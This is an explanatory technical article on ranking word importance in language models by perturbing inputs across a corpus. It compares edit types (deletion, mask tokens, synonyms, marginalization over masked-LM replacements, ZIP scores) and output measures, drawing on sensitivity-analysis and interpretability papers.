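# Ranking word importance in a language model by perturbing its inputs across a corpus

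## What the method does and where it comes from

Perturbation-based word importance is a method for finding which words a language model's output depends on. A researcher changes one word of an input text, runs the model on the altered text and records how much the output changes. Each trial measures the effect of one word in one sentence, so the researcher repeats the process across a collection of texts (a corpus) and pools the results to rank the vocabulary, starting with the words that affect the output most. The researcher can do this without access to the model's internals, using only its inputs and outputs.

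*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) ranks words in a similar way for a classifier that labels Amazon reviews of toys and games as spam or genuine. "Christmas" was among the words that pushed the classifier most strongly towards "spam", which a developer would want to know before trusting the filter.

### Words, occurrences and scores

A word is an entry in the vocabulary, and an occurrence is one appearance of that word at one place in one text. If "dull" appears 40 times in a set of film reviews, it is one word with 40 occurrences. Mor and colleagues treat a document as a sequence of words and call each word paired with its position a "token". "Occurrence" is less ambiguous, since "token" also means the word fragments that language models split their input into.

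An occurrence has a local score: the distance the output moves when the researcher edits that occurrence and leaves the rest of the text alone. A word has a corpus-level score, which pools the local scores of its occurrences. In symbols, let $y(d)$ be a number read off the model's output for text $d$, and let $d^{(i)}$ be the same text with an edit at position $i$. The change is

$$e_i(d) = y(d) - y(d^{(i)})$$

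and the local score is either this signed number or its absolute value.

Take a classifier that returns the probability that a review is negative, and take "dull" as the word to test. The researcher finds the texts that contain it, runs the model on each, deletes the word, runs the model again and subtracts. With three texts and invented numbers:

| Text | Before | After deleting "dull" | Change |
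|---|---|---|---|
| A dull film with a fine score | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| It is never dull | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Dull colours, gripping story | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The mean absolute change, 0.30, can serve as the corpus-level score of "dull". The researcher then scores every other word of interest in the same way and sorts the words by score. The researcher has to choose what to put in place of the word, which number to read off the output, and how to combine the changes across texts. Different choices can produce different rankings from the same model and texts.

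### A fixed prompt or a corpus

Studies of word importance come in two settings, and the literature often treats them as one.

In the fixed-prompt setting the words under test belong to a single instruction, and what varies is the material the model works on. Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024), in *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, tested system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of each user's message. One of their examples is "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python". They replace "Answer" with an underscore, run the model, restore the word, blank out "concisely", and so on to the end. The importance of word $k$ is

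$$w(k) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|a_{ij} - a_{ij}^{(k)}\right|$$

where $M$ is the number of user inputs, $N$ the number of answers drawn for each, $a_{ij}$ the score of the $i$-th answer to input $j$ under the full prompt, and $a_{ij}^{(k)}$ the score of its counterpart with word $k$ masked. Any number computed from an answer can serve as its score, such as its length in words. The sum over $i$ is there because the model samples its answers at random and gives a different one each time. In their experiments Hackmann and colleagues drew three answers per prompt but used only one user input with each, so the averaging over inputs, which is the part that would make a score general, did little work.

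Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, extended this method. They tested seven well-known prompts on 150 items from each dataset and edited every word in several ways, replacing it with synonyms or related words, or removing it. In their worked example, the prompt is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" and the question is whether 29 is prime. The model still answers correctly when "pause" replaces "breath", but it answers "composite" when "look" does. One of the two edits changed the answer, so "breath" scores 50 out of 100 on that item, and its final score is the average over all items. Gohari Sadr and colleagues describe this as a change in performance, but for classification tasks the formula counts any change from the original answer, so an edit that corrects a wrong answer raises the score as much as one that makes a right answer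 wrong.

In the corpus setting, as with the spam classifier, the words being tested are in the texts themselves, and each appears among different neighbours every time. Word frequencies differ enormously, whereas every word in a fixed prompt gets roughly the same number of trials. Mor and colleagues point out that summing noisy local scores therefore favours common words such as "the", while averaging them favours a word that appeared once and happened to matter. The choice of pooling formula thus matters far more here than with a fixed prompt.

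The two settings also differ in what a score describes. A score for "step-by-step" in one prompt applies only to that prompt. The phrase occurs in five of the seven prompts that Gohari Sadr and colleagues tested (they split on spaces, so it counts as one word), and it gets a separate score in each. They score positions, so when "solve" appears twice in one prompt, the two occurrences count as different items. Researchers pool a word's occurrences across contexts, and so draw a conclusion about the word itself, only in the corpus setting.

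### Two ancestors in statistics

Hackmann and colleagues modelled their procedure on permutation importance, a technique for tabular data that Breiman (2001) introduced in *Random Forests*. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, that vote on the answer. To learn which variables a forest relied on, Breiman took the rows not used to train each tree, shuffled one variable's values among those rows, and passed them through the tree. Shuffling breaks the link between the variable and the answer but keeps the same set of values. He then compared the forest's votes with the true labels and measured the variable's importance as the percentage increase in error.

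One of his datasets holds the votes of 435 members of Congress on 16 issues, and the task is to tell Republicans from Democrats. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest trained on the fourth vote alone had a test error of 4.3%, about as good as one trained on all sixteen. In his diabetes data, variable 8 ranked second, after variable 2, yet adding it to variable 2 lowered the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%, because it carried some of the same information. So a high score means that the fitted model uses a variable or word, but the other inputs may supply the same information.

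According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the manual for a statistics package, Breiman and Cutler withdrew the error rate as a yardstick in 2003 because it was too volatile when there were many variables. They recommended using the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

Shuffling works on a table because every row has a value for every variable. Text has no equivalent columns, so the seventh word of one review doesn't correspond to the seventh word of the next. Word methods therefore delete, mask or replace a word where it occurs. They can also work without true labels by comparing the model's output on the edited text with its output on the original.

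The closer ancestor is a method from the study of computer simulations. Max Morris, in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991), wanted to find the few inputs that matter in a slow simulation with many of them. The obvious approach is to settle on one typical configuration and vary each input in turn, but the result may hold only near that configuration. Morris varied one input at a time too, and did so from many randomly chosen starting configurations, or base points. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, give his "elementary effect" of input $i$ at base point $X$ as

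$$d_i(X) = \frac{y(X_1,\dots,X_{i-1},X_i+\Delta,X_{i+1},\dots,X_k) - y(X)}{\Delta}$$

where $y$ is the simulation's output, $k$ the number of inputs and $\Delta$ a fixed step, with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1. Sampling $r$ base points gives $r$ effects per input. Their mean, $\mu$, measures the input's overall influence. Their standard deviation, $\sigma$, shows whether the influence depends on where one starts: if the input acts in a straight line and independently of the others, every effect is the same and $\sigma$ is zero. A large $\sigma$ means that the response is curved or that the input interacts with others, and $\sigma$ alone cannot tell which. The design costs $r(k+1)$ runs, so ten repetitions with 20 inputs take 210.

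Effects of opposite sign cancel in the plain mean, so an important input can have a mean near zero. This matters a good deal for words. Morris read the mean together with the standard deviation. To avoid the cancellation, Campolongo and colleagues proposed in 2007 ranking inputs by $\mu^*$, the mean of the absolute effects. The absolute value discards the direction of the effect, but comparing $\mu$ with $\mu^*$ recovers it. When both are high, the input always pushes the output the same way. When $\mu$ is low and $\mu^*$ is high, the direction depends on the other inputs.

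In the word method each text plays the part of a base point, each word the part of an input, and the edit replaces the step $\Delta$. The division drops out, because a deletion has no length. If $T_w$ is the set of texts that contain $w$, and each contains it once, then

$$\mu^*(w) = \frac{1}{|T_w|}\sum_{d\in T_w}\left|y(d)-y(d^{(w)})\right|$$

where $d^{(w)}$ is text $d$ after the edit to $w$. For "dull" in the table above, the signed mean is 0.10, the mean absolute effect 0.30 and the standard deviation about 0.43. A ranking by the signed mean would put "dull" well down the list. The large spread points to the cause, which is that "never" reverses what the word does.

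The match with Morris's method is loose in three respects. His inputs are present at every base point, so each gets the same number of effects, while a word has effects only where it occurs. His base points come from a regular grid on which the inputs vary independently, but in texts that people wrote, certain words tend to occur together. He also had deterministic simulations in mind. A chatbot that samples its replies can give two different outputs for the same input, and taking absolute values turns that noise into apparent importance.

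Morris's design also explains the word "global" in much of this literature. Mazo and Tournier (2024), in *An inference method for global sensitivity analysis*, draw the usual line: local methods measure rates of change around particular points, global ones assess an input over the whole input space. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, add that a global method generally needs a probability distribution over that space. For words the corpus takes the place of the distribution. A ranking from film reviews is global with respect to film reviews, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for legal contracts. (Sobol indices, the best-known global measures, divide the variance of the output among inputs and their combinations.)

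### Erasing words from a neural network

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, made an early use of the idea on neural language systems. They began inside the network, setting single dimensions of its word vectors to zero, and then applied the same formula to whole words. For a word $w$ it reads

$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E_w|}\sum_{e\in E_w}\frac{S(e,c)-S(e,c,\neg w)}{S(e,c)}$$

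where $E_w$ is the set of test examples containing $w$, $S(e,c)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label $c$, and $\neg w$ marks the same quantity after erasing the word. This is an average relative change. As printed, the formula makes helpful words negative, because erasing a helpful word raises $S$. The published tables show them as positive, so the sign there must be the reverse, and a local score is in effect $S(e,c,\neg w)/S(e,c) - 1$.

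A score of that form cannot fall below −1 and has no upper limit, and it depends heavily on the probability the model gave the correct label before the word was erased. If erasing a word lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is about 9.5. If the probability drops slightly more, from 0.50 to 0.40, the score is only about 0.3. A few occurrences in texts where the model gave the correct label a probability near 1 can therefore put a word at the top of the list.

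Li and colleagues tested three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences with sentiment labels. One was a plain recurrent network (RNN), which reads a sentence word by word. Another was an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the network retains, and the last was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence both ways. Their accuracies on whole sentences were 0.453, 0.501 and 0.526. Some of the scores that Li and colleagues report:

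| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.463 | 5.593 | 0.742 |
| best | 4.916 | 2.448 | 0.548 |
| hated | 6.557 | 3.512 | 4.338 |
| disaster | 3.728 | 3.362 | 0.021 |

The highest-scoring words were just as plainly evaluative. "Masterpiece" led the list for both LSTMs, with a score of 104 in the bidirectional one, and "pathetic" led for the RNN. Li and colleagues attribute the LSTMs' higher scores to their gates, which they think help the network focus on sentiment words. That may be right, but a network that is more confident from the start has a smaller $S$ to divide by, so it would score higher on this formula even if its probabilities changed no more than another network's.

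The negative scores, which mark occurrences whose removal improved the prediction, are arguably more useful. They show where the network treated a word as having its usual sense although the context had changed it. "Best" scores 4.916 on average in the bidirectional LSTM, but −0.80 in a negative review containing "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film". Other cases involve concessions ("flat, but with a revelatory performance") and phrases such as "i should be enjoying this". A single average for "best" hides such differences because positive and negative scores can cancel, a problem that also worried Campolongo and colleagues in their simulations.

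### Gradients, attention and closed models

Perturbation competes with two families of methods that compute importance from the network itself. A gradient method computes how fast the output would change under a very small shift in a word's vector, whereas a perturbation makes a real change and measures the result. Li and colleagues objected that earlier gradient work treated the model's score as a linear combination of its inputs, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues cite evidence that gradients are easy to manipulate. Attention methods use the weights with which a network mixes information from different words as it processes a text. Those weights do not always identify the words that matter most to the prediction, and Hackmann and colleagues note that a word can receive heavy attention without affecting the output property of interest, such as reading level. Both families also require access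 to the network's internals, which companies that sell closed models do not provide. Some perturbations require this access too, and Li and colleagues could set a vector dimension to zero because they had trained the networks themselves. But a customer who uses a closed model over the internet can still change the input text and observe the output.

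## What to put in place of a word

A researcher who can change only the input text must choose what to put in place of a word, and that choice can affect the word's score. Suppose the instruction is "Reply in formal English" and the researcher measures how formal the model's reply is. Deleting "formal" leaves "Reply in English". If the model writes formally by default, its replies hardly change and the word scores close to zero. Changing "formal" to "casual" alters the replies a great deal, so the word scores high. Both scores are valid, because the first compares "formal" with no word at all and the second compares it with "casual".

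| Edit | The instruction becomes | What the researcher is asking |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Reply in English | Does the model need the word? |
| Neutral symbol | Reply in _ English | Does the model need the word, if something still marks its place? |
| Synonym | Reply in polite English | Does the exact wording matter? |
| Word of the same category | Reply in casual English | Does this value matter, as against another of its kind? |
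| Near neighbour in embedding space | Reply in informal English | Does a small move among word vectors matter? |
| Draw from a masked language model | Reply in plain English | What does the word add to what its context suggests? |

Replacing a word with a synonym can matter more than one would expect. Gohari Sadr and colleagues describe a prompt that tells GPT-4o mini to "ignore irrelevant information" in a word problem. Six members of a book club each pay $150 for snacks, $30 each for six hardbacks and $12 each for six paperbacks, for a total of $2,412. When "unrelated" replaced "irrelevant", the model counted only one hardback and one paperback per member and answered $1,152. The model sampled its answers at random, so a single pair of answers cannot show whether the wording or chance caused the difference.

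Replacements that are near neighbours in an embedding space are harder to interpret. An embedding space assigns each word a list of numbers, learned so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. DBSA, a sensitivity analysis for language models, picks its replacements from these neighbours. But opposites also appear in similar contexts, so a word's nearest neighbour may be a synonym or an opposite. A ranking built on these replacements mixes the effects of swapping in a synonym with the effects of reversing a word's meaning.

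Deleting a word and replacing it with a neutral symbol are the oldest edits. The literature often calls both "occlusion", a term from image recognition, where researchers covered up patches of a picture. Deletion shortens the text and may break its grammar. A symbol keeps the other words in their places, but the symbol itself can affect the model's output. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) warns that the remaining text may no longer be meaningful input for the model, a particular problem with language because models have become more sensitive to syntax.

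### Inputs unlike the training data

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, illustrate the danger of deleting words with an imaginary sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a.", which the classifier labels negative, so the word looks important. Deleting any other word that the grammar requires would have the same effect. In a negative review, no such deletion would change the label, even if it removed the word the label depends on. The scores would then measure the classifier's reaction to bad grammar. Pooling them over a corpus would not remove the error, because it would consistently raise words from positive reviews in the ranking and lower words from negative reviews.

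An edited text unlike anything in the training data is an off-distribution input. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, show how such an input affects a real classifier. The classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, a symbol normally used to fill out short texts to a common length, lowers the probability to 0.890. This is a drop of about 2.5 in the log odds, $\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$, which they use to measure importance, though few readers would think the comma makes the sentence positive. Kim and colleagues attribute such scores to neural networks, which tend to give lower probabilities on unfamiliar inputs and so inflate the importance of words that contribute little to the prediction.

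Editing a word can also make it look less important than it is. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important remaining word from a text for as long as the prediction holds. The few words left looked like nonsense, and people who read them found no support for any label, yet the models made the same predictions with high confidence. A model's confidence can therefore stay high when the evidence is gone, so a small change after an edit is weak proof that a word was unimportant. Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be unsure about reduced texts, and accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

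It is less obvious why this makes the scores wrong. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that the usual objection is too weak. That objection is that one cannot tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input was odd. For a given trained model, the cause is clear, because someone replaced a word and the prediction changed. A different model, trained on such edited texts, might have responded differently.

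Hase and colleagues object that importance scores can mislead people. Someone who hears that a word is "important" expects to learn how training led the model to treat that word as evidence. But on inputs that the training data never covered, the model's response depends heavily on things the data did not settle, such as the random numbers used to start training and the technical settings the designers chose. They call the resulting explanation "socially misaligned", a term borrowed from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it does not give people the kind of information they expect.

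In their simplified example, a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and a researcher tests each word by replacing it with a mask token, the symbol that stands for a hidden word. Every edited input is then the same lone mask token, which never appeared in the dictionary, so the classifier's output for it is close to arbitrary. Each word's score is the output for the word minus the output for the mask. To use invented numbers, suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.98 for "excellent" and 0.10 for "dull". If the mask gets 0.50, the absolute changes are 0.48 and 0.40, and "excellent" ranks first. If another training run produces the same outputs for every real word but gives the mask 0.90, the changes are 0.08 and 0.80, and "dull" ranks first.

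Hase and colleagues propose training the model on edited texts, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar to it. They add a copy of every text to its training batch, keeping the label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but made the models much more robust to edited inputs. They also found that some ways of removing words worked better than others, but retraining helped far more than any choice among them. However, a customer of a closed model cannot retrain it, and a developer who retrains a model gets scores for the new model, which may not apply to the old one.

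It is unclear how far this applies to editing one word at a time. Hase and colleagues remove at least half of a text, and input reduction removes even more. Removing one word is a much smaller change, and the training data of today's large models includes enough careless writing to contain many sentences with a missing word. But even a small edit can matter, since a single symbol shifted the output in the comma example.

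### Whether a mask token avoids the problem

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how combinations of words affect the output of 50 open models, which requires them to hide words in many combinations. They replace each hidden word with "a dedicated [MASK] token" and state that this removes the word's meaning without introducing off-distribution artefacts.

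The claim has some basis for a model such as BERT, Google's masked language model, which is pre-trained largely by guessing what a mask token hides. But the models in this study learned by predicting the next token, and Qin and colleagues' list of substitutes contains no mask token in BERT's sense. They used each model's token for unknown words where it had a suitable one, and otherwise its padding token.

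| Models | Token used as the mask | Its ordinary role |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Mistral, InternLM2 | Unknown-word token | Stands for text that the vocabulary cannot represent |
| Llama 3 | Reserved token | Has no assigned use |
| First-generation OLMo | Padding token | Fills out short texts |
| Most Qwen models, OLMo 2 | End-of-text token | Marks where a document stops |
| One Llama mixture-of-experts model | End-of-turn token | Marks where a speaker's turn stops |

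None of these replacements is neutral. Llama 2 can spell out almost any string from smaller pieces, down to single bytes, so its training text hardly ever produced the unknown-word token. Training gives a model little or no reason to learn anything about a reserved token, and it normally skips padding. In these cases the output after the edit depends on a symbol the model learned next to nothing about, as in the dictionary example. The end-of-text token, used for 24 of the 50 models, is familiar, but it means that one document is over and an unrelated one may follow. Placed in the middle of a question, it could make a model discount everything before it.

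BERT is pre-trained with a mask token, but the texts used to train it as a classifier never contain that token. Kim and colleagues left the mask token out of their 2020 comparison for this reason.

The choice of placeholder may also affect comparisons between models. Qin and colleagues report that larger models are less sensitive to the format of a prompt. Among the Qwen3 models they compare by size, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models received a padding token meant for images, while the smaller models and the 32-billion-parameter model received the end-of-text token. A difference between two sizes could therefore be partly due to the placeholder.

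Closed models usually don't let customers insert special tokens, so typing "[MASK]" sends a string of ordinary characters. An underscore, which Hackmann and colleagues used in their system prompts, may well be a better choice, since many worksheets and forms mark blanks that way. But a model trained on such blanks may fill in the missing word and respond as if it had never been removed. It takes little effort to try two or three placeholders and check that the ranking stays the same.

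### Averaging over plausible replacements

Kim and colleagues and Harbecke and Alt arrived in the same year at the same way out: put real words in the gap, many of them, and weight each by how well it fits. Let $d_{i\to v}$ be text $d$ with the word $v$ at position $i$, and let $p_{LM}(v\mid d_{-i})$ be the probability that a masked language model gives to $v$ when position $i$ is hidden. The output "without" the word is then the weighted average

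$$\bar y_i(d)=\sum_{v} p_{LM}(v\mid d_{-i})\;y(d_{i\to v})$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Harbecke and Alt define the word's local score as $y(d)-\bar y_i(d)$, with $y$ the probability of the class in question. Kim and colleagues convert $y(d)$ and $\bar y_i(d)$ to log odds before subtracting, and call the procedure input marginalization.

In the sentence about great fun, BERT gives "a" a probability of 0.009 as a replacement for the comma, and this replacement lowers the classifier's output only from 0.979 to 0.977. Replacing the comma with "not" cuts the output to 0.457, but "not" has a probability of only 0.002, so it barely affects the average. Strange replacements are still included in the average, but with tiny weights.

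The full method runs the classifier once for each of the 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary, at every position in every text. Kim and colleagues reduce this by skipping candidates whose probability falls below a threshold and rescaling the rest. With a threshold of 0.00001, they needed an average of 791 runs per position, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with the full calculation. With a threshold of 0.001, they needed 33 runs, and the correlation was 0.993. At the higher threshold, a 20-token sentence takes about 660 runs, compared with 20 for deletion. Harbecke and Alt draw 100 replacements at random for each position instead of listing the candidates.

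On film reviews, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with marginalization, against 0.175 when Kim and colleagues replaced words with the padding token. Marginalization's ten highest-scoring words in a positive review also covered more of the words tagged positive (72% against 64%). Its scores therefore look more sensible to people, but this doesn't prove that they describe the classifier better. Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring words with draws from BERT and measured how fast the prediction fell. Marginalization did slightly better on this test too, but BERT supplied the replacements for both the method and the test, which favors the method.

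Comparing a word with plausible alternatives can reveal effects that replacing it with a blank does not. In one negative review, "bit" softens "disappointing". Kim and colleagues found that marginalization gave "bit" a negative score, meaning that it pulled the classifier away from "negative", because a likely alternative such as "very" would have made the sentence harsher. Replacing "bit" with the padding token did not show this.

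Harbecke and Alt checked how much the choice of edit changes the scores. They scored every word in three datasets by deletion, by replacement with an unknown-word token and by averaging, then correlated the results within each sentence. Averaging correlated with deletion at 0.60 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 on sentiment, and only 0.25 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The last figure makes sense, since most deletions make a sentence ungrammatical and so change the correct answer. Two researchers who study the same model with different edits can therefore expect noticeably different rankings. The correlations don't show which method is right, and Harbecke and Alt say that no general way of evaluating explanations exists.

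### When the replacement restores the meaning

A masked language model chooses words that fit the context, and the word that fits best is often the original or something close to it. The formula makes the consequence exact. Let $q$ be the probability that the language model gives to the original word, and let $m$ be the average output over all the other candidates. Then $\bar y_i(d)=q\,y(d)+(1-q)\,m$, and the local score becomes

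$$y(d)-\bar y_i(d)=(1-q)\,\bigl(y(d)-m\bigr)$$

If the context gives the word a probability of $q = 0.95$, the score is a twentieth of what a comparison with only the other candidates would give, so a difference of 0.60 shrinks to 0.03. The shrinkage depends only on how predictable the word is, not on the model under study, so words that are predictable in most of their contexts will drop in a corpus ranking however much the model relies on them. Leaving the original word out of the average removes the factor $1-q$, but synonyms remain among the candidates and have a similar effect.

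Harbecke and Alt give the example of "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", a phrase from a review that their classifier correctly labels negative. They drew 100 replacements for "forced". The most frequent, "familiar", came up nine times and left the classifier certain that the text was negative. "Cold", "old" and "quiet" had no effect either, but "warm", "nice" and "wonderful" turned the prediction positive. Over the 43 draws that they list, the probability of "negative" averages about 0.55, so "forced" would score about 0.45. Using only the most likely replacement would have given it a score of zero. Averaging over many replacements is therefore much safer than relying on one fluent substitute. Harbecke and Alt also report the spread of the outputs as a separate measure of how sensitive the model is at that position, whatever word stands there.

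The shrinkage can be defended if the score measures the information that a word adds, as Harbecke and Alt interpret it, because a word that the context already gives away adds little. But this differs from how much the model relies on the word, which is usually what someone auditing a spam filter, for example, cares about.

The scores also depend on the language model that supplies the replacements. With BERT as released, "film" and "movie" scored 0.256 and 0.631 in reviews that the classifier had labelled positive, even though neither word expresses sentiment. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews and kept the same classifier, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. Harbecke and Alt add that a language model can produce grammatical text that makes no sense for the task, and that even the best models sometimes get the grammar wrong.

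### The ZIP score: a mixture of edits

Gohari Sadr and colleagues combine several kinds of edit in one number, the ZIP score (Zero-shot Importance of Perturbation). For each word of a prompt, they ask GPT-4 for ten versions that replace the word with a synonym and ten that replace it with a co-hyponym (a different member of the same category). They add one version with the word removed, making 21 candidates.

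Two filters then remove unsuitable candidates. The first uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns text into vectors, to measure each candidate's similarity to the original, and removes those at 30% or below. The second keeps only the altered prompts that GPT-4 classifies as meaningful and grammatically correct. Across the seven prompts, an average of 9.04 versions per word remain, fewer than half of the candidates.

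Gohari Sadr and colleagues chose the 30% threshold by judging 20 replacements by hand, all from one prompt. It agreed with their judgement in 95% of cases, compared with 85% for a 20% threshold and 65% for a 40% threshold. This is a small sample for setting a rule for all seven prompts, and they report no check on new words. They describe the rule as a comparison of whole prompts, but the values they list, such as 29.8% for "crack" in place of "solve", look more like comparisons of the two words alone, which would make the rule stricter. Long prompts that differ in one word should be far more alike than that.

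With $k$ surviving versions of word $w$ and $N$ test items, the score is

$$\mathrm{ZIP}(w)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d_t(P,P_j)$$

where $P$ is the original prompt, $P_j$ its $j$-th altered version, and $d_t$ the disagreement between the two answers on item $t$. For questions with a definite answer, $d_t$ is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree. For translation it is the absolute difference in BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of overlap with a reference translation. A significance test then separates the scores from the model's ordinary variation.

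In the "breath" example, GPT-4 also generates "glimpse", which the filters remove. The remaining words, "pause" and "look", have disagreements of 0 and 1, which give the score of 50. For translation, Gohari Sadr and colleagues suppose that the original prompt has a BLEU score of 0.85 and the altered ones 0.83 and 0.72, which gives $100\cdot\frac{1}{2}(0.02+0.13)=7.5$. Scores from the two kinds of task are not on a common scale.

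The grammar check filters out broken sentences without access to the model, but it complicates the ranking because it allows deletion for some words and not others. Deleting "step-by-step" from "Let's think step-by-step" leaves a good sentence, so the check keeps that edit. Deleting "work" from the longer prompt leaves "Take a deep breath and on this problem step-by-step", which fails, so "work" is tested only by substitution. Even when the check keeps a deletion, it is typically one of about nine edits, so the score mostly reflects substitutions.

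The mix of substitutions also varies from word to word, so two words whose meaning matters equally can get different scores. Suppose that for both words, synonyms never change the answer and changes of category always do. A word with eight synonyms and two category changes left after filtering scores 20, while a word with two synonyms and eight category changes scores 80. The difference comes entirely from which substitutions GPT-4 proposed and the filters kept. Reporting a separate score for each kind of edit would remove this problem but leave fewer trials for each score.

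### Replacements for generated text

A classifier gives one output per text, but a generative model produces many tokens, and each may depend on different parts of the input. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) adapts fluent replacement to this case by scoring the input tokens separately for each generated token. The method starts from random scores, picks 30% of the input tokens at random, and replaces them with predictions from RoBERTa, a masked language model derived from BERT. It then measures how far the probability of the generated token falls. A large fall raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers those of the tokens left in place. The cycle repeats until the generated token stays among the model's three most likely choices even after the method replaces the 70% of input tokens with the lowest scores.

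Changing many tokens at once gives information about all of them in each run, but it departs from leave-one-out editing, which changes one word at a time. ReAGent needs the probability of a chosen token, which only some closed services provide. Zhao and Shan tested it on six GPT and OPT models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters, and report that it reflected the models' behaviour more faithfully than seven established methods, most of them based on gradients or attention. Those models are small by 2026 standards, and a far larger model may be better at recovering the meaning of a text after RoBERTa has replaced almost a third of its tokens.

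## Measuring how far the output moves

After a researcher edits a word, the word's score depends on how they measure the difference between the original output and the new one. Suppose a shop's chatbot receives the question "Can I return opened headphones?" and replies "No, you cannot return opened headphones." After the researcher deletes "opened", it replies "Yes, you can return your headphones." A measure that sorts replies into yes and no gives the largest possible change, while one that compares word counts gives no change, because both replies have six words.

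| Output measure | What the researcher needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | The answer, reduced to a category | Any shift too small to change the category |
| Change in class probability | The probability of the class | Shifts among the other classes |
| Change in the log-probability of a fixed answer | Token probabilities for a text the researcher supplies | Whether the model would now give the same answer in other words |
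| Change in a score of the generated text | The text alone | Everything the score does not cover |
| Distance between two sets of answers | Many answers to each prompt, and a way to compare texts | The direction of the change |

### Labels and class probabilities

Gohari Sadr and colleagues score an edit 1 if it flips the model's label and 0 if it doesn't. This requires only the model's text output, so it works for closed models. But an edit that lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.55 scores 0, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 scores 1. Across a corpus, this understates the importance of words that usually appear with others of similar meaning. If "dull" occurs mostly in harsh reviews, next to "tedious" and "lifeless", deleting it will rarely change a label.

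The change in class probability captures these smaller movements. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.50 to 0.41 are both changes of 0.09, but in log odds (base 2) the first is 3.5 and the second is 0.5. Researchers can use log odds to measure how much evidence the word supplied, or probabilities to measure how often the output would be different. With three or more classes, tracking only one can miss a large change. If "neutral" stays at 0.40 while "positive" drops from 0.50 to 0.10 and "negative" rises from 0.10 to 0.50, the score for "neutral" is zero. Half the sum of the absolute changes over all classes is 0.40.

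For translation, ZIP uses the difference between two BLEU scores, which can also miss changes in the output. If one translation gets the subject wrong and the other gets the verb wrong, but both have a BLEU score of 0.60, the measured change is zero.

### The log-probability of a fixed answer

When the model writes free text, the researcher can keep its original answer and compute how probable that answer is under the edited prompt. For an answer $r$ made of tokens $r_1,\dots,r_n$,

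$$\log p(r\mid d)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(r_t\mid d,\,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

The researcher feeds the answer back to the model token by token and records each probability. The local score is $\log p(r\mid d)-\log p(r\mid d^{(i)})$. The model generates nothing new, so sampling adds no noise. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that small variations remain because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding.

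The weakness of this measure is that it scores only one exact string. Suppose the original answer was "Paris is the capital of France" and the edit makes "The capital of France is Paris" more likely instead. The log-probability of the original answer falls, even though the new answer means the same thing.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how much the choice of measure matters, working with whole sentences instead of words. Llama 3.1 8B writes a biography from a list of facts, and each attribution method picks the facts it rates as responsible for one sentence. Rezaee and colleagues then give the model only those facts, then everything except those facts, and measure how well the sentence is preserved each time. A large gap between the two results counts in the method's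 favour. One method picks facts whose wording resembles the sentence, and another, ESCI, is a small trained network.

| How they measured survival | Gap for string matching | Gap for ESCI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new text imply the old sentence? | 0.060 | 0.108 |
| Similarity to the closest new sentence | 0.240 | 0.023 |
| Log-probability of the old sentence | 0.725 | 0.124 |

ESCI does better than string matching when the test is whether the new text implies the old sentence. When the test is log-probability, string matching's gap is nearly six times ESCI's, which Rezaee and colleagues attribute to "verbatim phrasing". A fact that shares its wording with the sentence makes that exact wording more probable. Ranking words by log-probability could therefore favour words that the answer repeats from the prompt, even where the model would have made the same point without them.

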